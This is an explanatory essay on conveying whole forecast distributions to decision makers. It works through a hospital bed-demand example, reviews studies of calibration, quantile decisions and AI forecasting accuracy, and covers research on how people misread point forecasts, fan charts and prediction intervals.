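# How an AI advisor should convey a whole forecast distribution to a decision maker

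## What is a forecast distribution, and what does a decision maker need from it?

A forecast distribution is the set of values that an uncertain quantity may take, with the probability that a forecaster gives to each. A point forecast is a single number, such as the mean or the median. Forecast distributions are routine in finance and marketing, and the major weather agencies have produced them since 1992, according to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014), a statistician's review of five cases from practice. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now forecast too. People already consult them about things like future expenses, prices and demand, according to *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of such models on numeric questions.

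An advisor, human or machine, usually knows more about a quantity than one number can express, so it has to choose what to tell the person who will act on the forecast. That choice depends partly on mathematics and partly on how people read forecasts.

### One winter, two bell curves

Suppose a hospital must plan for the busiest day of its winter. Its advisor gives a 75% chance that no new flu strain arrives, in which case it expects peak demand to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 beds and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 10. There is a 25% chance that a new strain does arrive, and then the mean is 140 beds and the standard deviation is 20. The forecast distribution is a blend of the two curves, weighted by these probabilities. The figures are invented and real bed demand is messier, but the blend has an ordinary case and a less likely, much worse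 one, which is enough to cause most of the difficulties in conveying a forecast.

One way to describe the blend is by its density, a curve whose height shows how likely values near each point are. At 100 beds the height is about 0.03, so a peak of exactly 100 beds has about a 3% chance. At 140 beds the height is 0.005. The curve has a tall hump at 100, a long, low shoulder to the right, and a second bump near 140 that a reader could easily miss.

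Cumulative probability holds the same information in another form: for each number of beds *x*, the chance that demand ends up at or below it. Here it is

F(x) = 0.75 × Φ((x − 100)/10) + 0.25 × Φ((x − 140)/20),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At 150 beds the left-hand term contributes practically its whole 0.75 and the right-hand term contributes 0.25 × 0.69, which makes about 0.923. That leaves 7.7% for a peak above 150. A probability like this one, of an outcome beyond some extreme value, is a tail probability.

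The planner can also start from a probability and look up the number of beds that demand will stay below with that probability. This number is called a quantile. The median is the 50% quantile. A 90% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten, runs here from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

| Summary of peak demand | Value | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 beds | the average over many such winters |
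| Median | about 104 beds | demand is as likely to be above as below |
| 80% quantile | about 125 beds | demand goes higher one winter in five |
| 90% prediction interval | about 85 to 157 beds | demand falls outside one winter in ten |
| Chance above 150 beds | about 7.7% | roughly one winter in 13 |
| Chance above 160 beds | about 4% | one winter in 25 |

The mean, 110 beds, is higher than the median because demand is much higher in winters when the new strain arrives. The mean is a slightly odd number to plan around, because demand exceeds it in only about 35% of winters and it isn't typical of winters with or without the strain.

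The figures in the table don't cover the flu. To include it, the planner needs a joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of combinations of outcomes. If demand is split at 150 beds, there are four combinations: a new strain with demand above 150 (7.7%), a new strain with demand at or below 150 (17.3%), no strain with demand at or below 150 (75%), and no strain with demand above 150 (about one chance in five million). The planner can use these to calculate conditional probabilities, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Given a new strain, the chance of needing more than 150 beds is 7.7/25, or about 31%. The reverse probability, that of a new strain given demand above 150, is almost 100%.

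No hospital manager should believe the one-in-five-million figure. The arithmetic is correct, but the bell curve's tail is too thin to account for events such as a neighbouring hospital closing because of a burst pipe.

### Grading a distribution

If the peak turns out to be 155 beds, that one winter can't show whether the advisor failed, since the advisor gave a 7.7% chance to anything above 150. Over many forecasts, we can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check a forecaster's 90% intervals, we count how many of them contained the outcome, which Qin and Andriushchenko call coverage.

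Calibration alone is easy to achieve. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the outcome, as Qin and Andriushchenko point out, so a good forecaster also needs sharpness, meaning a narrow distribution. Suppose a rival advisor learns in October whether the strain has arrived. Its 90% intervals will be about 33 beds wide in quiet winters and 66 in bad ones, compared with 72 every year for the advisor that doesn't know. Both advisors are calibrated, but the rival's forecasts are far more useful.

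A proper scoring rule rewards both calibration and sharpness, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Qin and Andriushchenko start from the interval score, which for a 90% interval is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower is better. If the hospital's distribution is right, an advisor that honestly reports the interval as 85 to 157 scores about 87 on average. An advisor that ignores the flu and reports 84 to 116 scores 32 in most winters but about 165 on average, because its misses are so large. An overly cautious advisor that reports 60 to 200 almost always scores 140, because the outcome rarely falls outside its interval.

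For yes/no questions, the counterpart is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. If an advisor believes the chance is 7.7% and reports *r*, its expected score is 0.077(1 − r)² + 0.923r², which is smallest when *r* is 0.077.

All of this grades the forecaster, though. A scoring rule is silent on what the hospital manager believes after reading the message.

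### Questions the advisor did not see coming

Different users need different quantiles or other summaries of the same forecast distribution. Raftery sorts users into five types, all of which could be found in one hospital. The canteen manager is a "Low Stakes User" for whom a single number is enough. The board wants a general sense of how uncertain the winter is. A ward manager who sees 118 beds full wants to know whether that is out of line with expectations (without a new strain it would be, since demand goes higher in fewer than 4% of such winters). The head of nursing wants to run out of beds no more than one winter in twenty, which points to 157 beds. A finance director who can put a price on an empty bed and on a cancelled operation could in principle compute the cheapest number of beds to staff.

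Raftery leans towards giving each reader as little as possible, even a single quantile. The strongest support for this in the review comes from the International Whaling Commission, which had to cap the Inuit hunt of bowhead whales. The cap depended on the largest catch that would not shrink the stock, which nobody knew. Raftery and colleagues worked out a full distribution for it. The commission's scientists recommended the 5% quantile as the ceiling, the commission accepted it, and policy makers then largely ignored the rest of the distribution. The approach worked for ten years, during which the stock grew and the hunt continued.

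But everyone there had agreed beforehand that they wanted no more than a 5% risk of a shrinking stock, so one number was enough. An advisor that writes to a hospital in September often has no such agreement. In November, a laboratory might confirm a new strain, or the health ministry might offer to fund a temporary ward for any hospital with more than a 5% chance of needing 150 beds. These events raise unanticipated questions, meaning questions about the forecast that the advisor did not know its reader would have when it wrote the message. Suppose the message said "about 110 beds, 90% interval 85 to 157". The manager can partly assess the ministry's offer, since 157 is the 95% quantile and so the chance of needing more than 150 beds must be at least 5%. But the manager can't work out from the message that, with the new strain, the forecast should have a median of 140 and a 95% quantile of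 about 173.

A decision maker may also need more than a distribution of beds. Using the example of an accident and emergency department, *Forecasting and its Beneficiaries* (2021) argues that the distribution of admissions is important but that a decision maker can't act on it. It recommends adding the resulting distributions of costs, staff numbers and waiting times. That seems right, but it makes the advisor's job harder, because each added quantity gives the reader more to ask about.

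### Three places to lose the truth

Suppose the manager comes away believing that the chance of needing more than 150 beds is close to zero. The manager could have formed this belief in three quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which it was.

The distribution itself may be wrong, and writing about it more clearly would not correct it. An advisor that never considered a new strain would give 84 to 116 as its 90% interval, but the peak would fall within that range in only about 70% of winters.

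An advisor can also have the right distribution but leave part of it out of the message. Suppose the advisor correctly reports a mean of 110 beds and a standard deviation of about 22. A manager who knows some statistics will assume a bell curve and calculate a 3.3% chance of more than 150 beds, less than half the true figure, and about a 1% chance of more than 160, when the true chance is 4%. The manager has used the information correctly, but the mean and standard deviation don't show the distribution's hump and shoulder.

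A reader can also misread a complete message. Raftery describes an experiment in which people had to decide whether to post a warning for winds above 20 knots. People shown the probability of winds above 20 knots made few errors, but those shown the probability of winds below 20 knots made far more, although either number gives the other by subtraction. The wording caused the extra errors, and charts can cause similar ones.

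To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare the advisor's distribution with what later happens, the message with the advisor's distribution, and the reader's answers with the message. A study that only checks whether readers' answers were close to the outcome can't separate the three.

### How good AI forecasts are in late 2026

The evidence on whether an AI advisor has a distribution worth conveying improved a great deal during 2026. The main comparison has been with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The institute cautioned that it had last questioned superforecasters in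 2024, so the comparison rests on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time, and that the overlapping margins of error fit parity better than AI superiority. Half of the benchmark comes from prediction markets, and contestants see the market's price on those questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries on that half, including the superforecasters' own, and found none that demonstrably beat the market's price after correcting for the number of tests.

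The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, that the professionals led the latest round by 0.26 points, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The best humans and the best bots are therefore about level, with the humans perhaps slightly ahead. Most of these bots are purpose-built systems that search the news and pool several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

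It is less clear how much of this applies to a hospital's bed count, because most of the testing concerns yes/no events. Forecasters on ForecastBench give the probability that something will happen, and as of July the institute was only planning to add quantile questions in the autumn. Metaculus collects whole distributions on numeric questions. In the spring contest, 21 of the 99 questions that both teams answered were continuous, and the bots led by 3.47 points on those, though Metaculus warns against relying on samples that small.

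In the largest numeric test, however, the models' intervals were too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The best model's intervals contained the answer 79.1% of the time and the worst model's 61.5%. For answers above 100,000, most models' intervals contained the answer less than 65% of the time. These figures are probably higher today, because the tested models have since been replaced and each company's newer models generally did better in the test. Even so, testing a 90% interval checks only two points of a distribution, and neither is far out in the tail.

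Conditional questions, like those the laboratory's news would raise, have been tested even less. Alexander, writing in November 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought the models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess how the models compare with an average smart person. A new benchmark is a few months away.

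## Why not give only the number or the advice that the decision calls for?

The whaling commission could work with one number because it had agreed in advance how much risk to accept. Most people who ask for a forecast haven't decided that, so even a perfect forecaster wouldn't know which number to give them.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, compares three imaginary forecasters of a volatile asset price. The statistician knows how the simulation generates prices and reports the true mean each day. The optimist says 5 every day, and the pessimist says 0.05. Over 100,000 simulated days, the statistician has the lowest squared error. But the pessimist has a lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist has the lowest relative error, which is the miss divided by the forecast (0.87 against the statistician's 0.97). The statistician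 loses on these two scores only because they reward reporting something other than the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who is told the scoring rule beforehand gets 0.86 on absolute error and 0.75 on relative error. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either disclose the score or name the feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

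### What a missing bed costs

If the hospital's loss is the square of the error, its best single number is the mean, 110 beds. If the loss is the absolute error, the best number is the median, 104. Neither loss fits a hospital well, since a missing bed may mean a cancelled operation and a spare one means an idle nurse. When errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the best forecast is a quantile, as Gneiting (2011) explains in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*.

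The level of that quantile follows from a short argument. Suppose the manager has staffed *q* beds and is considering one more. With probability F(q), demand is at or below *q* and the extra bed stands empty. With probability 1 − F(q), a patient needs it. The extra bed is worth having as long as

(1 − F(q)) × cost of a missing bed > F(q) × cost of a spare bed.

The two sides are equal when

F(q) = cost of a missing bed / (cost of a missing bed + cost of a spare bed),

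and the manager should stop there. Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, calls the fraction on the right the critical ratio.

The table applies the rule to the hospital's forecast distribution, with average costs in units of one spare bed.

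| Cost of a missing bed | Quantile | Beds to staff | Average cost at that number | Average cost at 110 beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as a spare bed | 50% | 104 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| 4 times a spare bed | 80% | 125 | 37.1 | 41.4 |
| 19 times a spare bed | 95% | 157 | 58.0 | 165.4 |

The mean of 110 beds is not the best choice for any of these three hospitals, because it would be best only if a missing bed cost about 1.8 times as much as a spare one. Staffing to the mean raises the average cost by 6% when the two costs are equal and by 11% when a missing bed costs four times as much, but nearly triples it when a missing bed costs nineteen times as much. A conventional single number therefore does little harm unless one kind of error costs far more than the other.

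The same logic applies to yes/no decisions, such as whether to open a temporary ward in case demand exceeds 150 beds. If the ward costs C and needing it but not having it costs L, the manager should open it when the chance of exceeding 150 is greater than C/L. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to checking whether the quantile at level 1 − C/L is above the threshold. If the ward costs 5% of the loss it prevents, the relevant quantile is the 95% quantile, 157 beds, so the manager should open it. If it costs 10%, the relevant quantile is the 90% quantile, about 145 beds, so the manager shouldn't.

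### Serving readers whose stakes are unknown

An advisor that doesn't know these costs could report the distribution and let each reader pick the quantile that fits. This works only if readers can take the probabilities at face value. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that perfectly calibrated yes/no forecasts give any reader who does so, whatever the reader's loss function. The first, "no surprises", is that the reader's average loss matches what the forecasts led them to expect. The second, "no regrets", is that no other rule for turning these forecasts into actions would have done better on average.

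"No regrets" is weaker than it sounds, because it compares only different uses of the same forecasts. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) point out that a predictor that ignores all the evidence and always reports the long-run frequency is also perfectly calibrated. An advisor could give a 25% chance of a new strain every September without reading a laboratory report, and its readers would have no reason to regret how they used the forecasts, even though an advisor that read the reports could have served them better.

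Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, and how much that matters depends on the decision. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024), it rains on 20% of the days when the forecaster says 40%, and on 80% of the days when the forecaster says 60%. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 50% loses nothing, but someone whose threshold is 30% also takes one on the days with a 40% forecast, when the true chance is only 20%. Hu and Wu therefore measure miscalibration as the most anyone could lose by trusting the forecasts, among all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and colleagues explain that no finite sample is enough to estimate that worst case in general. They make it measurable by considering only simple corrections, such as those that never reverse the order of the forecasts.

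Calibration gets harder still when the forecast covers many possible outcomes rather than one yes/no event. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, according to Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*. A cheaper requirement, decision calibration, goes back to *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). In the version that Kiyani and colleagues use, one sorts the forecasts by the action they would lead the reader to take, and then requires them to be right on average within each group:

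E[1{a is the best action given f} × (Y − f)] = 0 for every action a.

Here f is the forecast, Y is the outcome, and the term in braces is 1 for forecasts that make *a* the best action and 0 for all others. Suppose the forecasts that would lead the manager to open the temporary ward give, on average, a 12% chance of a peak above 150 beds. Then the peak must exceed 150 beds in 12% of those cases. Individual forecasts in the group can be wrong, as long as their errors cancel out.

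Kiyani and colleagues prove that if decision calibration is all the reader knows about the forecaster, acting as if the forecast were true gives the best worst-case result. One forecaster can offer this guarantee to several users at once if it is decision calibrated for each of them. Kiyani and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule for forecasts without the guarantee. On bike-rental data with three staffing levels, it did slightly worse than trusting the forecast on ordinary test data (a payoff of 0.463 against 0.474). It did better (0.412 against 0.393) when the outcomes were as bad for a trusting reader as the forecaster's limited calibration allowed.

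Passing a test for each user requires knowing what the users might do. Omniprediction asks for less prior knowledge. An omnipredictor is a single forecaster that does about as well, for every loss in some large class, as whichever rival is best for that particular loss. Its error is the largest gap

E[ℓ(p, Y)] − E[ℓ(f, Y)]

over all losses ℓ and all rivals f, where p is the omnipredictor's own forecast. For yes/no outcomes, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, give methods whose error shrinks like 1/√n with n data points, ignoring logarithmic factors. A forecaster that serves one known loss can't learn appreciably faster than that. In terms of data, then, not knowing the readers' stakes costs almost nothing.

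Kim and colleagues extended this to sets of quantiles in October 2026. Any reasonable score for a quantile forecast is a weighted sum of protect-or-not decisions like the temporary ward, each with its own threshold. Their algorithm tracks the decisions on which it has done worse than a competing forecast and gives those more weight in the next forecast. They tested it on weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, combining forecasts from 18 research groups at 23 quantile levels. It beat two existing combinations of those forecasts, with the largest lead three and four weeks ahead, where forecasting is hardest. The main comparisons use the algorithm's best setting in hindsight, but on the national figures a setting fixed in advance did at least as well as the existing combinations. The guarantee covers only the quantiles in the set, so a forecast that stops at 99% doesn't help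 a planner whose costs call for the 99.5% quantile.

All these results concern a reader who knows the relevant costs, believes the forecast and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Most also assume that the reader is risk neutral, caring only about the average result. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, relax that assumption, but the amount of data needed then generally grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the forecast. All the results also assume that the reader takes in all 23 quantiles accurately.

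### The same beds, a different flu

A distribution of beds alone can't answer conditional questions, even if both the distribution and its reader are perfect. If a laboratory confirms the new strain, the chance of a peak above 150 beds rises from 7.7% to 31% in the hospital's joint distribution. A second advisor could give the same distribution of beds and the same 25% chance of a new strain, but think the strain doesn't affect demand, perhaps because the vaccine works well. For this advisor, the chance would stay at 7.7% after the confirmation.

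The two advisors would send the same messages in September and earn the same scores on their bed forecasts. But after the laboratory's news, a planner who accepts a one-in-twenty risk of running out should staff 173 beds according to one advisor and 157 according to the other.

The manager can use the September message to work out only a range for the chance of a peak above 150 given a new strain. Such a peak has a 7.7% chance overall, so the chance of both the strain and the peak is at most 7.7%. Dividing by the strain's 25% chance puts the chance of the peak given the strain between zero and 31%. That range is too wide to plan with, and calibrating the bed forecast better, or for more kinds of loss, would not narrow it.

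To answer the question, the advisor has to forecast combinations of outcomes, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes/no events have 1,024. Decision calibration helps somewhat because the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of things forecast, as Lu and colleagues note. But when the reader's payoff depends on combinations, each combination counts as a separate thing to forecast. Gibbs and Tibshirani leave omniprediction for several quantities at once as an open problem.

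### Why not just ask about the stakes?

The advisor conveys the whole distribution because it doesn't know what the reader wants. A conversational advisor can ask the manager, then compute the best number of beds and leave out the quantiles.

There is good reason to give only the number or the advice, because people are bad at the newsvendor problem. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) reviews decades of experiments in which people ordered too little when the profit margin was high and too much when it was low. One explanation is that they start from average demand and don't adjust far enough. Feedback helps, but people usually stop improving before they reach the optimum. A manager with a flawless forecast and a nineteen-to-one cost ratio would therefore probably staff fewer than 157 beds.

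Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, built an advisor of this kind for small businesses. A language model asks the owner for details such as the cost of holding stock, the cost of running out and delivery times, and records the answers in a table. A conventional solver computes the policy, and a language model explains it. Inventory costs were 32.1% lower than when the language model GPT-4o handled both the conversation and the calculation. Giving GPT-4o the exact costs and delivery times made no significant difference, so its weakness was in calculating. Current models calculate far better, so the gap would probably be smaller today. The larger limitation is that both systems told the owner what to order, so the study did not test giving someone a forecast distribution and leaving the decision to them. The owners were also simulated by a language model trained on hundreds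 of real dialogues.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, compared advice with probabilities. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was 17% or more. All four groups saw a forecast of the night's low temperature. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw that chance as a number of days out of 100. The fourth saw a recommendation from a computer aid that applied the 17% rule correctly, so students who always followed it would have made the best possible decisions.

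| What participants saw besides the temperature | Average shortfall per day against the best decisions | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 |
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |

These figures are for participants who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. The advice group did not do significantly better than the group that saw only a temperature. It did worse than the days-out-of-100 group and the percentage group, but the first difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and the second was not significant. On nights just above the 17% threshold, when the aid recommended salt, the advice group left the roads unsalted about half the time. Among participants who began with the less accurate forecasts, the format made no significant difference.

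I take this as evidence against unexplained advice more than against advice as such, since the participants never learned what threshold the aid used.

Only two of the 155 participants who saw the probabilities described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those who reported a threshold for salting put it at around 30% on average, rather than the 17% that this comparison gives. Giving the recommendation and the probability together may work better than giving either alone. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) went on to study advice and false alarms in the same salting task in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), they concluded that people are more likely to trust and follow warnings that come with a probability.

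A shop that reorders the same product every week and has its costs in its accounts probably needs only the computed order. The choice is harder for a hospital, because few managers could say whether a cancelled operation is four times or nineteen times as bad as an idle bed, and the recommendation is 125 beds in the first case and 157 in the second. With the distribution, the manager can see that the chance of running out is 20% with 125 beds, 10% with 145 and 5% with 157. Many people who can't name that ratio can say whether the lower risk is worth the money for more beds.

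Stakes also change after the advice arrives. If the ministry offers to pay three-quarters of the cost of each spare bed, the cost of a missing bed relative to a spare one goes from four to one to sixteen to one, and the best number of beds to staff rises from 125 to about 154. A manager who knows only "staff 125 beds" can't work that out and has to go back to the advisor.

The advice is also hard to pass on to colleagues, because it mixes a forecast with one person's priorities. "Staff 125 beds" might come from an advisor who expects an ordinary winter but puts more weight on avoiding a shortage, or from one who expects a bad winter and treats a shortage and a surplus as equally bad. A finance director with different priorities can't tell which, and so can't adjust the advice to fit them.

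Receiving only a number or advice might also weaken the manager's own judgment over time. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommended number and then revised their forecast. They gave the recommendation a fitted weight of 0.65 when it came from a company's AI, and 0.55 when it came from a personal AI or a human expert. Average errors fell by more than a third, so deferring was mostly sensible. The experiment doesn't show whether people's own forecasting gets worse after years of relying on such recommendations.

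Deferring is more dangerous when the manager knows something that the advisor doesn't. Suppose colleagues abroad report cases that lead the manager to put the chance of a new strain at 50% instead of 25%. With the two bell curves, the manager can weight them equally and find that the 80% quantile rises from 125 beds to 145. A manager given only the recommendation of 125 beds would know that it is too low but not by how much.

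## What do people read into a single number, a range or a word?

Most forecasts reach people as a number, a range or a word such as "likely", and readers fill in the rest of the distribution themselves. They often get it wrong, but many of their errors follow a pattern, so an advisor can allow for them.

### Six charts of an inflation forecast

McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of forecast formats in *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper. They recruited 300 people representative of the UK public and 75 experts, including central bank staff, financial journalists and doctoral students in economics. Each participant saw five charts, one at a time, each showing eight periods of inflation in an invented economy and a forecast for the next three. About 150 members of the public saw each of the six main formats. Correct answers earned a bonus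 of up to £2.10.

The simplest format was a point forecast, drawn as a single line. The fan chart added a dark band around that line with a 70% chance of containing the outcome, and a wider, lighter band with a 90% chance. The range format used two dotted lines, with a 99% chance that the outcome would fall between them. The box plot had a box for the middle 50% and whiskers out to 99%. The dot plot marked the central forecasts of nine forecasters, unlike a quantile dotplot, whose dots stand for equally likely outcomes. The speedometer was a dial that pointed at the most likely value, with a probability printed on each coloured zone.

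About 80% of the public and more than 95% of the experts identified the most likely value to within 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. This is some evidence that showing uncertainty does not obscure the main forecast.

The point forecast did badly on everything else. When McMahon and colleagues asked how much uncertainty the chart showed, half the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell, and the other half saw little uncertainty. The second answer is defensible if taken literally, since the chart showed none. The public's answers to a later question, about how likely inflation was to fall between two given values, are harder to defend. With a point forecast the right answer was "cannot tell", and nearly all the experts chose it, but more than 75% of the public gave a probability. They did the same with the dot plot, which shows only how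 much the forecasters disagree, even though nine forecasters who agree closely can all be wrong.

| Format | Public who gave the right probability | Experts who gave the right probability | Public who knew that values near the forecast are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan chart | 50% | 80% | 68% |
| Speedometer | 42% | 65% | 65% |
| Box plot | 42% | 29% | 59% |
| Range | 17% | 6% | 60% |
| Dot plot | right answer: "cannot tell" | right answer: "cannot tell" | 60% |
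| Point forecast | right answer: "cannot tell" | right answer: "cannot tell" | 54% |

The percentages are regression estimates. McMahon and colleagues report success rates near zero on the probability question for point forecasts and dot plots, even for experts. Those rates apparently exclude people who correctly answered "cannot tell", so they can't be compared with the other rates.

The plain range probably did somewhat better than the 17% figure implies, because McMahon and colleagues marked one other answer for it as "understandable", meaning neither strictly right nor strictly wrong. The experts also did no better than the public with the range or the box plot, which suggests that the question measured more than skill in reading charts.

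The test was also coarse, because apart from 0% and 100% the possible answers were bands about 25 points wide, such as "1%-24%". A hospital manager who thought the chance of a peak above 150 beds was 20% would have ticked the same box as one who knew it was 7.7%. Half the public still failed the test when given the best format.

### What a fan chart can and can't do

McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart does best overall, and they used it in a second experiment on how people react when a forecast turns out to be wrong. The use of fan charts is currently disputed. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts, arguing that they added little to what the Bank could say more directly.

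The fan chart leads partly because people liked it more. On accuracy alone, the speedometer did slightly better with the public, scoring 0.73 against 0.71 when the central value and the questions about uncertainty counted equally. But the public rated the fan chart easier to understand (4.1 out of 7 against 3.3), and the experts disliked the speedometer even more. Such ratings are weak evidence of how well people understand a chart. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021), a review of how the public reads forecasts, describes a study of climate charts in which people's sense of how well they understood a chart was largely unrelated to how well they answered questions about it. People also tend to prefer whatever they have seen before.

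A fan chart would suit a hospital that wants to see its bed demand week by week, but it would not give the manager the chance of running out at some point in the winter, because each band applies to one week at a time. Suppose the top of the 90% band is exactly 150 beds in each of ten weeks, so that each week has a 5% chance of exceeding it. The chance that at least one week exceeds 150 would be 40% if the weeks were independent and 5% if they rose and fell together perfectly, but the fan chart would look the same in both cases.

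The hospital's forecast is also lopsided, with a long tail of bad winters. McMahon and colleagues leave to future research the question of how to communicate asymmetric risks.

### A range that looks like a day and a night

People can misread a range so badly that they miss the uncertainty altogether. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, tested weather forecasts that came with an 80% prediction interval. For example, a forecast might show a daytime high of 41°F in the middle of a bracket from 38°F to 44°F, with a key explaining each number. Some participants gave the top of the bracket when asked for the most likely daytime high and the bottom when asked for the nighttime low. In all, 36% took the bracket to show the day's high and the night's low.

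Joslyn and Savelli call this a deterministic construal error, in which the reader mistakes a picture of uncertainty for a picture of a definite quantity. They first assumed that they had drawn the bracket badly, so they tried broken lines and a bar with blurred ends, which design experts recommend for showing uncertainty. They also turned the bracket around, put the key inside the forecast, and drew a separate line to show the actual change from day to night. Readers kept making the error even when they replaced the bounds with the forecast and a plus-or-minus figure, which meant that a reader had to do arithmetic to make it.

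Removing the picture worked. When participants read a plain sentence instead, 94% identified the high and the low correctly. The sentence began "80% chance that the daytime high will be between", according to the article's *Corrigendum* (2022). Joslyn and Savelli suggest that a picture makes a forecast feel concrete, and that people ignore the key when they think they already know what the picture means. Weather websites often show a high and a low, so participants had reason to expect them.

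A hospital manager who sees a bracket from 85 to 157 beds might conclude that the quietest day of the winter will need 85 beds and the busiest 157, because the manager expects bed counts to rise and fall over the season. A safer message is "There is a 90% chance that the busiest day of the winter will need between 85 and 157 beds."

Expertise doesn't reliably prevent the error. In one study that Joslyn and Savelli review, a third of professional weather forecasters thought deeper colour on a rainfall map meant more rain, when it meant a higher chance of rain. They also note that most experiments can't detect the error, because the researchers tell participants at the start that the chart shows uncertainty. The Bank of England's instructions told participants this for several formats, explaining that the fan chart's bands reflected "the likelihood of other possible outcomes". A manager who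 sees the same chart in a slide deck may not get that explanation.

### Where ranges improve decisions

Even so, in three experiments, Savelli and Joslyn found that participants who saw prediction intervals were more decisive and better at identifying unreliable forecasts than those who saw only a single temperature. Participants who saw intervals also gave a narrower range when asked for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them.

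This seems to conflict with the Bank's finding that half the public saw little uncertainty in a point forecast. The likely reason for the difference is that most people have been caught in rain that nobody forecast, so they add their own margin of error to a temperature, but few have tracked an inflation forecast. In the Bank's second experiment, people started with ranges that were too narrow, and fan charts widened them slightly. A manager who has run a hospital for twenty winters may add a margin of error to a lone "110 beds", while a newly appointed finance director may see little uncertainty in it. The advisor can't tell how much margin the reader will add.

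The intervals helped mainly because participants could see whether the temperature that mattered, such as freezing, lay inside or outside the range. Most people can't explain a prediction interval in their own words, according to Joslyn and Savelli's review, but they don't need to for this comparison. Decisions were about equally good with the bracket and with the sentence, although people who misread the bracket could make serious mistakes about whether to issue a warning.

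For the hospital, the 80% interval is about 89 to 145 beds. A threshold of 150 lies outside it, so the manager can see that a peak above 150 is fairly unlikely. To conclude that the chance is less than 10%, the manager needs to know that the advisor left equal chances above and below the range. Otherwise, the manager can conclude only that the chance is no more than 20%. Writing "one winter in ten goes above 145" would help.

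The benefit doesn't seem to be confined to students, who take part in much of this research. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) found that intervals also improved decisions in a much broader group of users, and that the advantage did not depend on education. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) found in three road-salting studies that more numerate participants made better decisions when forecasts included probabilities, but that probabilities did not seriously harm any group. With the other predictors removed, more numerate participants did better whatever the format, so part of their advantage probably comes from skill at making decisions rather than at reading forecasts.

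### The shape readers put inside a range

When the threshold lies inside the range, the reader has to guess how the probability is spread between the bounds. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, studied how 194 psychology students made those guesses. Each student read about the yearly rainfall of four invented towns. One text gave an average of 30 inches and a 95% chance of being within 12 inches of it. The others gave 90%, 75% and 60% intervals, with widths chosen so that every town had the same bell curve. The students then estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average, with 15 to 20 seconds for each estimate. The right answers were about 38%, 68% and 86%.

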